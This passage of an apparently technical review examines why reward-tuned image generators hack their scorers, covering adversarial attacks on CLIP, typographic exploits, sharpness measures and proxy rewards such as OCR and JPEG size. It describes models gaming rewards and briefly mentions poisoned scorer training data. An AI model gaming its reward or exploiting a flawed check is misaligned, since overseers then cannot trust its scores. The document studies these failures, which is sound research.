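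Kim and Sim's best supporting evidence comes from classifier guidance, an older way of steering a diffusion model that adds the gradient of a classifier's output at each denoising step. They cite earlier findings that ordinary classifiers make the images worse when used this way, and that classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples do less damage. A scorer has the same role in reward tuning as the classifier has in guidance, so a scorer that is vulnerable to adversarial examples may do similar harm. Tuning can produce adversarial examples if someone designs the reward for that purpose, and Clark and colleagues list them among the things DRaFT can train a generator to make. The dispute is about whether tuning with a preference scorer also produces them when nobody intends it.

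### How much a tiny change can add

The arithmetic behind fooling images applies to scorers too. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 values. Suppose the score's gradient has an average size of 0.00001 per value (an invented figure), and each value changes by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. If the score is roughly linear over that distance and every change has the right sign, the score rises by

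$$786{,}432 \times 0.00001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.031$$

People would not notice the change. HPSv2 is a cosine similarity multiplied by 100, so 0.031 is 3.1 points on its usual scale. The table compares this with measured gaps between generators. The first two gaps come from Wu and colleagues, and the others come from Kim and Sim, who used HPSv2.1, which *ReNO* (2024) describes as an improved version.

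| Generators compared | Scorer and prompts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 | HPSv2, photographs | 0.19 |
| GLIDE and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | HPSv2, photographs | 3.49 |
| Stable Diffusion XL and 3 | HPSv2.1, HPSv2 test prompts | 1.56 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL | HPSv2.1, HPSv2 test prompts | 5.35 |

GLIDE has the lowest average score and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 the highest of the 20 generators in Wu and colleagues' photograph ranking, so an invisible change could raise an image's score by nearly the whole gap between them. Single images vary more than these averages. The spread Wu and colleagues report between groups of 80 prompts implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 to 2 points for single images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, depending on the style. A rise of 3.1 points would still put an average image from that generator among its best-scoring ones.

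Random noise of the same size typically changes the score by only about 0.0035 points. Its signs are random, so the contributions mostly cancel, which makes the effect smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{786{,}432} \approx 887$. A scorer can therefore be stable under ordinary noise and accurate on its test set but still very sensitive to one particular pattern.

The result depends on the invented gradient, but even with a gradient ten times smaller, the change would be worth 0.3 points, which is still more than the gap between the two versions of Stable Diffusion. A bigger problem is that a generator may not be able to produce the required pattern, because it doesn't set pixel values one at a time. For an image of this size, Stable Diffusion's decoder turns 16,384 numbers into pixels.

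An exploit too subtle to see would make the score useless as a measure of quality, but the pictures would look as good as before. In reward hacking they look worse, so the adversarial account also requires that tuning continue until the changes are large enough to see. There is some evidence that it does. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, found that generators tuned with DRaFT or ReFL often produced over-detailed images with high-frequency noise.

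### Attacks on CLIP

*FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) attacked CLIP with the fast gradient sign method, which takes the step in the calculation above. The altered photograph looked almost identical to the original but had a much higher CLIP similarity to the target text.

In their second test, Liu and colleagues started with a picture of a dog made by BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, and adjusted BigGAN's input code to maximize the similarity to "A photo of a cat". The similarity rose and the colours shifted a little, but the picture still showed a dog. Restricting the search to a generator's images was therefore not enough to prevent the exploit, although the search did produce a cat when they averaged the score over random alterations of the image. They illustrate each test with one example, which shows that such attacks exist but not how often they work.

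Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for single images that score highly for many captions at once. For captions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and CLIP similarity $s$, they solved

$$\max_x \min_k s(x, c_k)$$

Maximizing the lowest similarity keeps the search from producing an image that fits a few captions very well and the rest badly. The first captions were the titles of ten famous paintings.

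| Image | Similarity to the titles |
|---|---|
| Each real painting, with its own title | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Gradient search from random noise | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Gradient search from an existing picture | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Evolutionary search without gradients | 0.32 to 0.38 |

The evolutionary search needed only CLIP's scores, but it had to score some 560,000 images, with about 31 candidates in each of 18,000 rounds. In another test, it searched for one image to match 25 ImageNet classes, and the resulting image outscored 97.9% of the real photographs of those classes. The same image outscored 74% of the photographs on average for the 975 classes that the search had not targeted.

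Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's modality gap. CLIP's image vectors and text vectors don't fully align, so a photograph and a good caption for it reach a similarity of only about 0.3 out of a possible 1. This leaves room for unnatural images to score higher than natural ones.

Two features of these images matter for reward tuning. First, the evolutionary search used Stable Diffusion's own decoder, so the decoder can produce images that fool CLIP. The search didn't use the denoising network, which might rarely produce the inputs the decoder would need to make such images. Second, a single image can score highly for many captions, which suits a generator that uses the same weights for every prompt. Clark and colleagues saw tuned generators collapse to very similar high-scoring images, but they were training on the aesthetic predictor. That predictor ignores the prompt, so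 one image could score highly for every prompt without this weakness in CLIP.

The CLIPMasterPrints attacks are also visible. When Freiberger and colleagues started from an existing picture, they had to allow changes of up to 15/255 per pixel value, because limits of 10/255 or less gave poor results. They attacked CLIP and two related networks, BLIP and SigLIP, but not the preference scorers built on them. Training on people's choices might reduce the weakness, but Wu and colleagues trained HPSv2 for only 4,000 steps and left CLIP's earliest layers unchanged, so much of the weakness probably remains.

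### Sharpness during a tuning run

Kim and Sim propose a way to measure the fragility while tuning is under way. Their sharpness is the score minus the lowest score within a small distance $\rho$ of the image, averaged over images:

$$S_1 = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\| < \rho} r(x + \epsilon)\Big]$$

They approximate the minimum by taking one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. For small $\rho$, $S_1$ is about $\rho$ times the length of the gradient, so it measures how steep the score is at the image. In the worked example, changing every value by 1/255 is a step of length 3.5. If all the gradient's values are the same size, the sharpness for that step is 0.031, the same as the rise calculated before.

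Kim and Sim tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and tracked the sharpness alongside the scores from two held-out scorers. Sharpness correlated negatively with both, at −0.802 for PickScore and −0.669 for ImageReward. They conclude that a scorer agrees less with people where its score is steep. They then train against a flattened score, which is the lowest score within the radius.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because all the measurements come from one run and both quantities may drift as training goes on. Suppose sharpness rises steadily and PickScore falls steadily, for unrelated reasons, and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 15% of its quantity's total change. The expected correlation is then about −0.79, almost exactly what Kim and Sim found for PickScore. It would be better to compare images from the same checkpoint to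 see whether people like the sharper ones less. Correlating the changes from one checkpoint to the next would also remove most of the drift.

The held-out scorers only approximate people's judgement. Kim and Sim say these scorers are informative only if their weaknesses differ from those of the training scorer. PickScore, which has the stronger correlation, shares its starting network with HPSv2. ImageReward is more independent, but it is a poor guide to newer images. On the test set that accompanies *HPSv3* (2025), a more recent scorer, ImageReward matched people's choices on 58.6% of pairs and PickScore on 65.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

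Even a real link between sharpness and reward hacking wouldn't show what caused it. The score's gradient may be larger on images with a lot of fine detail, whether or not that detail raised the score. Sharpness would then rise as a side effect of the hacking, because the tuned images became more detailed.

### Whether access to the scorer's gradient matters

The main objection to the adversarial view is that generators also hack scorers when training never uses the scorer's gradient. Hong and colleagues trained the generator Janus-Pro by reinforcement learning on three rewards: HPS, an object detector, and a vision-language model that checks whether the image fits the prompt. Each reward rose during training while measures of other qualities fell. In the HPS run, those measures began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps.

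Other researchers think that using the gradient makes reward hacking worse. Hong and colleagues attribute this hypothesis to Zhang and colleagues, and *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) also states that gradient methods carry a higher risk of reward hacking. Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) make the argument more precisely in *ReDiF*. They argue that backpropagation follows the scorer's gradient exactly for every image, while policy-gradient training follows it only on average and with noise from the sampler. They add that policy-gradient training is still not immune to reward hacking.

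A single denoising step shows what the blurring does. Suppose the step produces $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where the network computes $\mu$, $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise, and $r$ is the resulting score. Then

$$\nabla_\mu\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(\mu + \sigma\epsilon)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla r(\mu + \sigma\epsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(\mu + \sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big]$$

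The middle expression needs the scorer's gradient and the right-hand one needs only its scores, but they are equal. With the same noisy sampler, both methods therefore maximize the same objective, the score averaged over the noise. Averaging flattens narrow peaks. It multiplies the height of a ripple $\sin(kx)$ in the score by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, so a fine ripple with $k\sigma = 3$ shrinks to about 1% of its height, and a broad one with $k\sigma = 0.3$ keeps 96%. DRaFT normally uses a sampler without noise, so it can climb the fine ripples too. But averaging leaves a straight slope unchanged, so it gives no protection against the linear effect calculated earlier.

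The two methods also differ in how many images they need. If the score is linear in $n$ values, a gradient estimated from $N$ scored samples has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{1 + n/N}$ with the true gradient. With 10,000 samples, the cosine is 0.11 for 786,432 pixel values but 0.62 for the 16,384 inputs to Stable Diffusion's decoder. Freiberger and colleagues ran their evolutionary search on the decoder's inputs because pixel space is too large. Training without gradients should therefore have great difficulty finding static that depends on individual pixels, but much less difficulty finding broad changes that a few weights control.

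### Comparisons at equal scores

A fair test would tune the same generator on the same scorer, with and without the scorer's gradients, and compare the images at equal scores. Comparing them after equal training time would make the slower method look safer because it had optimized less. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports this effect for the KL penalty, which slowed the rise in score but led to similar reward hacking at comparable scores.

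Zhang and colleagues come closest to such a test. They tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with several methods, using the same 1.5 million prompts, until the scores levelled off. They also had people compare the images. The scores below are for test prompts from the same collection.

| Method | Uses the scorer's gradient | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Rank by human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
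| No tuning | no | 0.170 | 5.783 | not ranked |
| Policy gradient | no | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training | no | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |

Policy-gradient training and DRaFT reached nearly the same ImageReward score, but the aesthetic score rose with policy-gradient training and fell with DRaFT, and people preferred the policy-gradient images. This supports the claim that using the reward model's gradients makes hacking worse, but the two runs also differed because Zhang and colleagues added the original training loss to their policy-gradient method to prevent overoptimization. DRaFT's aesthetic score also did not drop on a second set of prompts, where it was about the same as the untuned generator's. And ReFL, which also uses the reward model's gradients, had a higher aesthetic score than DRaFT even though its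 ImageReward score was much higher.

Xu and colleagues generated 64 images per prompt with an untuned generator and kept the one that a scorer ranked highest. Images selected with HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2, averaged 0.63 on ImageReward, and raters preferred them to the generator's ordinary output 67% of the time. A generator tuned on ImageReward with ReFL averaged 0.61, but raters preferred its images only 58% of the time. A similar ImageReward score was therefore a weaker sign of quality when the generator had been trained on ImageReward. Gradients may have little to do with this difference, because selection can only return images that the untuned generator already makes.

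Tighkhorshid and colleagues hold more of the set-up fixed, but they compare methods at equal training budgets. They trained a generator to reproduce in 5 steps what Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes in 50, and rewarded similarity to the original image as measured by frozen networks. When CLIP was the only frozen network, policy-gradient training reached an FID of 27.4 and backpropagation reached 31.8. FID is a distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. The backpropagation runs also used a sampler without noise and cut the gradient calculation short, so the scorer's gradient is only one possible cause of the difference. Policy-gradient training also led to reward hacking when they ran it for 50 epochs instead of the planned 20, with artifacts appearing by epoch 35.

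*VARD* (2025) reports that a value-based reinforcement learning method resisted hacking better than ReFL and DRaFT-1. But the method did worse without its KL penalty, so the penalty accounts for at least part of the difference.

Results differ widely among methods that use gradients. Kim and Sim tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with four such methods. AlignProp, which backpropagates through a random number of final steps, gained 1.4 points of HPSv2.1 on the HPSv2 test prompts and lost 0.34 points of PickScore. ReFL gained 11.4 points of HPSv2.1 and 1.4 points of PickScore. If PickScore is a fair check, ReFL led to less reward hacking than AlignProp even though it raised HPSv2.1 far more. Access to the gradient can't explain this difference, because both methods have it.

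*Explore or Converge?* (2026) argues that reward hacking arises because training applies one final score to every denoising step, as if all steps were equally informative. This can't be the whole explanation either. Kim and Sim found that DRaFT-LV, a variant of DRaFT-1 that computes the gradient through only the last step, still raised the HPSv2.1 score while the images got worse.

### Attacks without gradients

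Supporters of the adversarial view can reply that attacks don't need gradients either. Nguyen and colleagues evolved their first fooling images using only a classifier's confidence scores, and Freiberger and colleagues did the same with CLIP's similarity scores. Policy-gradient training may be another such black-box attack, so the results of Hong and colleagues don't refute the view.

The reply makes the view harder to test. If attacks with and without gradients both count, the view no longer predicts which training methods will hack a scorer. It can still predict that fine noise should be more common with gradients and that broad changes should dominate without them. The published examples loosely fit this prediction, since Zhang and colleagues saw high-frequency noise after gradient tuning, while Hong and colleagues saw oversaturated colours and duplicated limbs after reinforcement learning.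 But the two groups used different generators and mostly different scorers, and Clark and colleagues also got more colourful, less photorealistic images when they tuned on HPSv2 with gradients. Kim and Sim measured sharpness only in a gradient-tuned run and leave policy-gradient training to future work. If sharpness stayed constant in a run like Hong and colleagues' while the images got worse, the kind of fragility Kim and Sim describe would not be necessary for reward hacking.

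## The view that exploits show what the scorer has learned

Many exploits are easy to describe. Tuned generators have written words above turtles, put cat fur on mice and turned photographs of animals into paintings. A rival to the adversarial view is that these patterns are accidental feature visualizations, which show what the scorer has learned to reward. Clark and colleagues come close to this position when they write that reward hacking "points to deficiencies in existing rewards". They consider finding those deficiencies quickly a crucial step toward fixing the scorer.

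### The untuned generator as a baseline

When a visualization method uses a generator as its image prior, researchers cannot be sure which parts of the picture come from the generator. Reward tuning partly solves this problem, because researchers can give the generator the same prompt and starting noise before and after tuning, as Black and colleagues do in their illustrations. The first picture shows what the generator would have drawn anyway, so the differences in the second come from tuning the generator to raise the score.

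The formula for the ideal distribution under a KL penalty, $p^* \propto p_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, makes this argument more precise. Let $A$ be any property of an image, such as containing lettering. Adding up the probabilities of all images with and without $A$ gives

$$\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(\text{not } A)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(A)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{not } A)} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid A\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{not } A\big]}$$

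The expectations are averages over the reference model's images for the prompt. A property becomes more common exactly when the images that have it have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than the images that lack it. Suppose that 1% of the reference model's images contain lettering, and that lettering adds 0.5 to the score of any image (both figures are invented). At $\beta = 0.1$, tuning multiplies the odds of lettering by $e^5 \approx 148$, so about 60% of the tuned model's images contain it.

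The same formula explains why people can recognize the result. Images full of static are extremely unlikely under the reference model, so lettering or a change of style will be more common than static unless static scores far higher.

But a property can also spread because it accompanies something else that the scorer rewards. Black and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts such as "a bear washing dishes" and based the reward on LLaVA's descriptions of the images. Nearly all the images became more like cartoons. The researchers suggest that LLaVA may recognize the content of simple, cartoon-like pictures more easily, which would be a fact about the scorer. They also suggest that most of the generator's training images of animals doing human activities are cartoons.

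In that case, the drift can occur even if the scorer doesn't reward cartoons as such. Suppose 80% of the reference model's correct pictures are cartoons, compared with 30% of the incorrect ones, and tuning with a scorer that rewards only correctness raises the share of correct pictures from 10% to 90%. The share of cartoons then rises from 35% to 75%.

### Exploits of a known rule

File size can test this view because we already know what the scorer measures. Black and colleagues used DDPO to tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 for small or large JPEG files, with resolution fixed at 512 × 512 pixels. For small files, the generator removed backgrounds and smoothed the animals. For large files, it added high-frequency noise and sharp edges, which JPEG compresses poorly. Someone who saw only the images could make a good guess at what the scorer rewarded.

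With more training, the large-file generator produced only noise, so a generator keeps its pictures legible only up to a point. For their main examples, Black and colleagues hand-picked the last checkpoint before the images deteriorated, so some of the legibility in published exploits comes from that choice.

### Misspelled numbers above turtles

Black and colleagues also used DDPO with LLaVA as the scorer on prompts of the form "n animals". The generator learned to write something like the requested number on the image instead of drawing that many animals. One image shows eight turtles under the letters "sixx ttutttas".

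They identify this as a typographic attack, in which writing in a picture changes how a network classifies it. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) had studied these attacks on CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. Co-author Alec Radford had noticed that CLIP was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks when it turned out that CLIP was using text to classify images.

OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* attributes this to multimodal neurons, which respond to the same concept in several forms. One responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", so dollar signs on a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. The attack also works with pen and paper. In an example shown in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*,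 CLIP classifies an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" as an iPod.

Goh and colleagues found these neurons by using feature visualization and looking up the images that most activated each neuron. Two years later, reward tuning exploited the same property without access to the scorer's weights or gradients. This agreement is some of the best support for the view, because interpretability researchers had already described what the exploit seems to show.

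The exploit doesn't establish which part of the scorer is responsible, though. LLaVA's image encoder is a version of CLIP, but a different one from the network in which OpenAI reports these neurons. The comparison between LLaVA's description and the prompt may contribute as well. It uses a measure called BERTScore recall, which turns each word into a vector and looks for the closest match in the description $d$ to every word in the prompt $c$:

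$$r = \frac{1}{|c|} \sum_{i} \max_{j} \cos(c_i, d_j)$$

A description such as "turtles under a sign that says six" contains both words of the prompt "six turtles". It could score well however many turtles are visible, because recall does not directly penalize extra words. In that case, LLaVA might have read the sign correctly and described the picture accurately, and the mistake would be in how the description was compared with the prompt. The exploit also does not show that CLIP can't count, since OpenAI lists neurons that appear to count.

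### Cat fur on mice, dogs and bears

Clark and colleagues set out to fool a classifier. They used DRaFT to tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts for one animal, rewarding images that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified as another. The reward was the negative cross-entropy, the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the target class. With "cat" as the target, the generated mice, dogs and bears took on cat-like textures but mostly kept their own shapes.

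Clark and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on texture. Geirhos and colleagues had already shown, using different methods, that networks trained on ImageNet are biased toward texture. As with the typographic attack, the exploit is convincing evidence largely because independent research had reached the same conclusion.

On its own, it would be harder to interpret. The prompt still specifies a mouse, so a mouse with odd fur is probably much closer to the generator's usual output than an animal with a cat's body. The generator might therefore have changed texture first even if the classifier responded just as strongly to shape. Clark and colleagues present the method as a way to study the biases of both diffusion models and classifiers.

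Other things besides fur also raise the "cat" output. Searches on pixels have produced images that people can't recognize but that classifiers classify with near certainty. The exploit shows a feature that the classifier responds to and the generator can easily draw.

### Three scorers and their styles

Clark and colleagues also used DRaFT to tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2, with the same 45 animal names as prompts. They trained separate versions for photographs and paintings because the scorers rate the two differently. Images from models tuned on different scorers look quite different even when they start from the same noise. HPSv2, for example, favours bright colours over photorealism.

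The aesthetic predictor's style can be traced to its training data. Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated images in that data are mostly artwork. When they tuned a generator on the predictor with DDPO, its naturalistic animals became artistic drawings. PickScore and HPSv2 started from the same network and used the same loss, so their different styles presumably come mainly from the comparisons they were trained on.

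Each style is largely independent of the subject. A generator tuned on HPSv2 with only the 45 animals applied the same style to other subjects. Generators tuned on human preferences drew detailed pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Clark and colleagues combined two styles without further training by adding the weight changes from the PickScore and HPSv2 runs.

In separate, larger runs, they measured how far tuning raised the HPSv2 score. The table gives averages over HPSv2's test prompts, multiplied by 100.

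| Generator | Tuned on | Training prompts | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | not tuned | none | 26.95 |
| Stable Diffusion XL 0.9 | not tuned | none | 27.73 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | PickScore | HPSv2's | 28.70 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPSv2 | PickScore's | 33.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPSv2 | HPSv2's | 35.36 |

Tuning raised the raw score from 0.2695 to 0.3536, a gain of 8.41 points. Stable Diffusion XL 0.9, a much stronger generator, scores only 0.78 points higher than the untuned model. With these averages in the Bradley–Terry formula, HPSv2 predicts that people would prefer the tuned model's image to Stable Diffusion XL's more than 99.9% of the time. That isn't credible, because two people agree on only 78.1% of HPSv2's test pairs. Most of the gain must come from something the scorer rewards far more than people do.

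A preference for certain styles is the most obvious thing the scorer may have learned. A generator tuned with PickScore's training prompts kept 78% of the gain on HPSv2's prompts, so most of the change doesn't depend on the particular prompts. The gain was smallest for photographs, at 7.5 points compared with 8.3 to 8.9 for the other categories, which is consistent with a scorer that gives higher scores to less photorealistic images. Tuning on PickScore also raised the HPSv2 score by 1.75 points, more than twice Stable Diffusion XL's lead. The two scorers may both reward certain styles, but some of that gain could be a real improvement in quality.

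### Why one image can win

The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so the generators tuned on it could collapse to the same image for every animal. The predictor is linear. Its score is $w \cdot v + b$, where $v$ is CLIP's image vector, $w$ is a vector of fixed weights and $b$ is a constant. If all the image vectors have the same length, the score is highest when $v$ points in the same direction as $w$, which suggests that the final image is close to a feature visualization of that direction in CLIP's vector space.

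Clark and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse with dropout, which switches off a random part of the predictor at each evaluation. The images still collapsed at a dropout rate of 95%. This is expected for a linear predictor, because dropout makes individual scores noisier but leaves each image's average score unchanged, so the best image stays the same. The researchers also rewarded differences between images in the same batch. This increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score, and the images could become overly stylized.

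### Exploits of newer scorers

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models still encourage garbled text that nobody asked for. Its generator also became too photorealistic, even when the prompt specified a cartoon. Black and colleagues saw the opposite drift, so reward tuning doesn't always push images toward the same style. But the two studies used different generators as well as different scorers, so we can't attribute the contrast to the scorers alone.

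A single image often doesn't reveal this kind of drift on its own. The same work therefore uses a vision-language model to compare each image with one that the frozen reference model made for the same prompt. The argument that exploits show what the scorer has learned depends on this same comparison.

Some exploits leave little doubt about what the scorer rewards. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe generators that produced gigantic text overlays when the reward measured text rendering. Their general explanation is that a scorer compresses many human criteria into one number. Some easily measured traits, such as high contrast, survive the compression, and tuning amplifies these "survivor features". They add that a scorer trained on poisoned data may associate unnatural patterns with high scores. Tuning might then bring out a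 planted pattern, and the exploit would clearly show what the scorer had learned.

Other reports are less specific. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) found that tuning on PickScore tends to reduce image quality and that a text-recognition reward slightly reduces aesthetic appeal. It attributes both effects to bias in the reward models, but a loss of quality doesn't identify the feature that caused it. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, preference scorers led to recurring styles, colours and visual templates, each of which could be a learned preference. GenEval, a reward that checks whether the requested objects are present, led to missing or simplified backgrounds, but that may only be because it gives no credit for a background.

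Hong and colleagues tuned image generators on rewards for aesthetics, human preference and consistency with the prompt, and in every setting the generator produced unrealistic artifacts that still scored highly. This result is harder for the view to explain, because different scorers should lead to different exploits if each exploit depicts what a particular scorer has learned. Supporters can reply that many scorers are derived from CLIP and may have learned the same things, but the scorers may also fail to penalize the same defects.

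### Predictive patterns that people don't notice

The exploits so far involve things people can see. A theory of adversarial examples suggests that a network can also learn useful patterns that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

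$$\mathbb{E}[y\, f(x)] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. Standard training uses both robust and non-robust features because it rewards accuracy, whether that accuracy comes from an ear or from a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

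To test the theory, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets whose labels look wrong to people:

1. Take an image, such as a dog, and choose a different target class, such as "cat".
2. Change the image slightly, so that a standard classifier labels it "cat" but people still see a dog.
3. Give the changed image the label "cat".
4. Train a new classifier on these images and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

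They chose the target class at random in one version and gave every class a fixed target in the other, so that all the dogs might become "cats". The table shows how often the new classifiers were right on ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
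| Changed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The version with fixed targets is more striking because a classifier that learned to call anything dog-shaped a "cat" would misclassify ordinary dogs. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class in ordinary images.

Preference scorers could learn such patterns too. Their loss falls whenever they use a difference between two images that predicts which one people chose, even if people didn't notice it. If people usually reject images from a weak generator such as GLIDE, any faint trace typical of those images would help predict their choices. Tuning might then amplify traces of the more popular generators. A slight pattern would have a large effect on the score, as on the adversarial view, but the scorer would have learned the pattern from its training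 data.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how far the theory goes, arguing that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should also be able to learn good general representations from them alone. The objection matters for scorers because CLIP learned from captions, whereas Ilyas and colleagues experimented on classifiers trained on class labels.

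Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples may have other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one trained network. To find them, they train four more copies of the network from different random starts and measure how much an adversarial change alters the copies' average output. If it alters the output about as much as a real change of class would, the attack has used features of the data, but if it has almost no effect, the attack has exploited a bug.

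On CIFAR-10, weak attacks often found bugs, but stronger ones mostly used features of the data. Bugs were also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues built examples that did not carry over to the copies, small random crops, rotations and colour changes returned about 86% of them to their original label. About 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the false label under the same changes. By analogy, an exploit that survives long tuning and works on many different pictures is more likely to reflect the scorer's training data than a quirk of its weights. Retraining the scorer from another random start would test this directly.

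However, the theory makes it harder to interpret exploits as feature visualizations. Ilyas and colleagues point out that priors that make explanations of a network easier to read also hide predictive features the network uses. A generator is a very strong prior of this kind. The scorer may really have learned to reward the lettering or fur in a tuned image, while a fainter pattern in the same image also raises the score but goes unnoticed.

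## The view that the scorer measures too little

A third explanation is that a scorer measures only some of the qualities people want in a picture, so tuning raises those at the expense of whatever the scorer leaves out. This explanation doesn't depend on steep directions in the score, as the adversarial view does, or on patterns the scorer has learned, as the view of exploits as feature visualizations does. He et al. apply it to rule-based rewards, which check one attribute and so can't capture a picture's overall quality.

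Skalse and colleagues' strict definition gives this view some support, because it makes almost any scorer hackable if it omits a quality people care about. Hackable here means only that a worse generator with a higher score exists. Experiments are needed to show whether tuning finds that generator.

### A reward with nothing learned in it

The clearest case is the reward for images that JPEG compresses badly. JPEG cuts a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. In a photograph of a sky or a wall, most of these amounts round to zero and take up almost no space. In static, few of them do, so the file is large. Nobody trained this procedure on examples, and it has no features of the kind a neural network has.

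Black and colleagues rewarded file size, and DDPO ended up producing pure noise. Clark and colleagues built a different reward from the same algorithm. They rewrote JPEG so that gradients could pass through it, fixed the compression at a factor of four, and rewarded the distance between an image $x_0$ and its reconstruction:

$$r(x_0) = \|x_0 - d(c(x_0))\|^2$$

where $c$ compresses and $d$ decompresses. This measures what compression loses, whereas file size measures what it has to keep. DRaFT backpropagated through the reward and DDPO never saw a gradient, yet overoptimization led to much the same place. Clark and colleagues' images filled up with high-frequency texture and lost their meaning, and an octopus grew more than eight arms.

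In both cases the score was accurate. Noise is hard to compress, so the generator did not fool the scorer, and the exploit does not reveal anything the scorer had learned wrongly from training data. The pictures became worthless because the reward did not require them to show an animal.

An obvious objection is that nobody thinks large files are good pictures. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the reference model's images, and neither experiment tested whether file size or reconstruction error has that correlation. The example shows that optimization can destroy qualities that a score doesn't measure, but optimizing a more sensible score might do less damage.

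### Legible words on degraded pictures

Rewards for accurate lettering are a fairer test, because people who ask for a sign do want to be able to read it. *Flow-GRPO* trains on prompts of the form "A sign that says", followed by the words. Text-recognition software (OCR) reads the image, and the reward is

$$r = \max\Big(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\, 0\Big)$$

Here $N_e$ is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the recognized text into the requested text, and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of characters requested. A sign that should read "BAKERY" but reads "BAKRY" needs one edit for six requested characters, so the image scores 0.83 regardless of what else is in the picture.

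The same work trains a second generator on GenEval's rules for objects, colours and positions. For counting, the reward is $1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, so an image with three giraffes instead of four gets 0.75. The table shows runs without a KL penalty, and its last four rows come from varied prompts not used in training. DeQA is a vision-language model trained to rate image quality.

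| Measure | Untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Tuned on text recognition | Tuned on GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.93 | not reported |
| GenEval | 0.63 | not reported | 0.95 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 3.66 | 2.77 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.39 | 5.13 | 4.93 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 21.79 | 21.16 |

Every general measure fell in both runs. He and colleagues repeated the text experiment for 600 steps and got a similar result. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93, while the HPSv3 score fell from 9.70 to 8.11. The two teams share several members, so this isn't an independent replication. In an example from He and colleagues, the prompt is for a storefront with a word on it. The word is readable, but the picture around it is noisy and the background is blurred.

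OCR software is a neural network, so unlike JPEG it could in principle have been fooled, but in these examples it wasn't. People can read the words too, and the score was accurate about the one thing it measured.

The damage was avoidable, however. With a suitable KL penalty and longer training, *Flow-GRPO* reached a text accuracy of 0.92, and DeQA ended almost exactly where it started, at 4.06. So the claim that any incomplete measure fails when optimized is too strong, and the view is incomplete without an explanation of when an omitted quality suffers.

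### One scorer at a time

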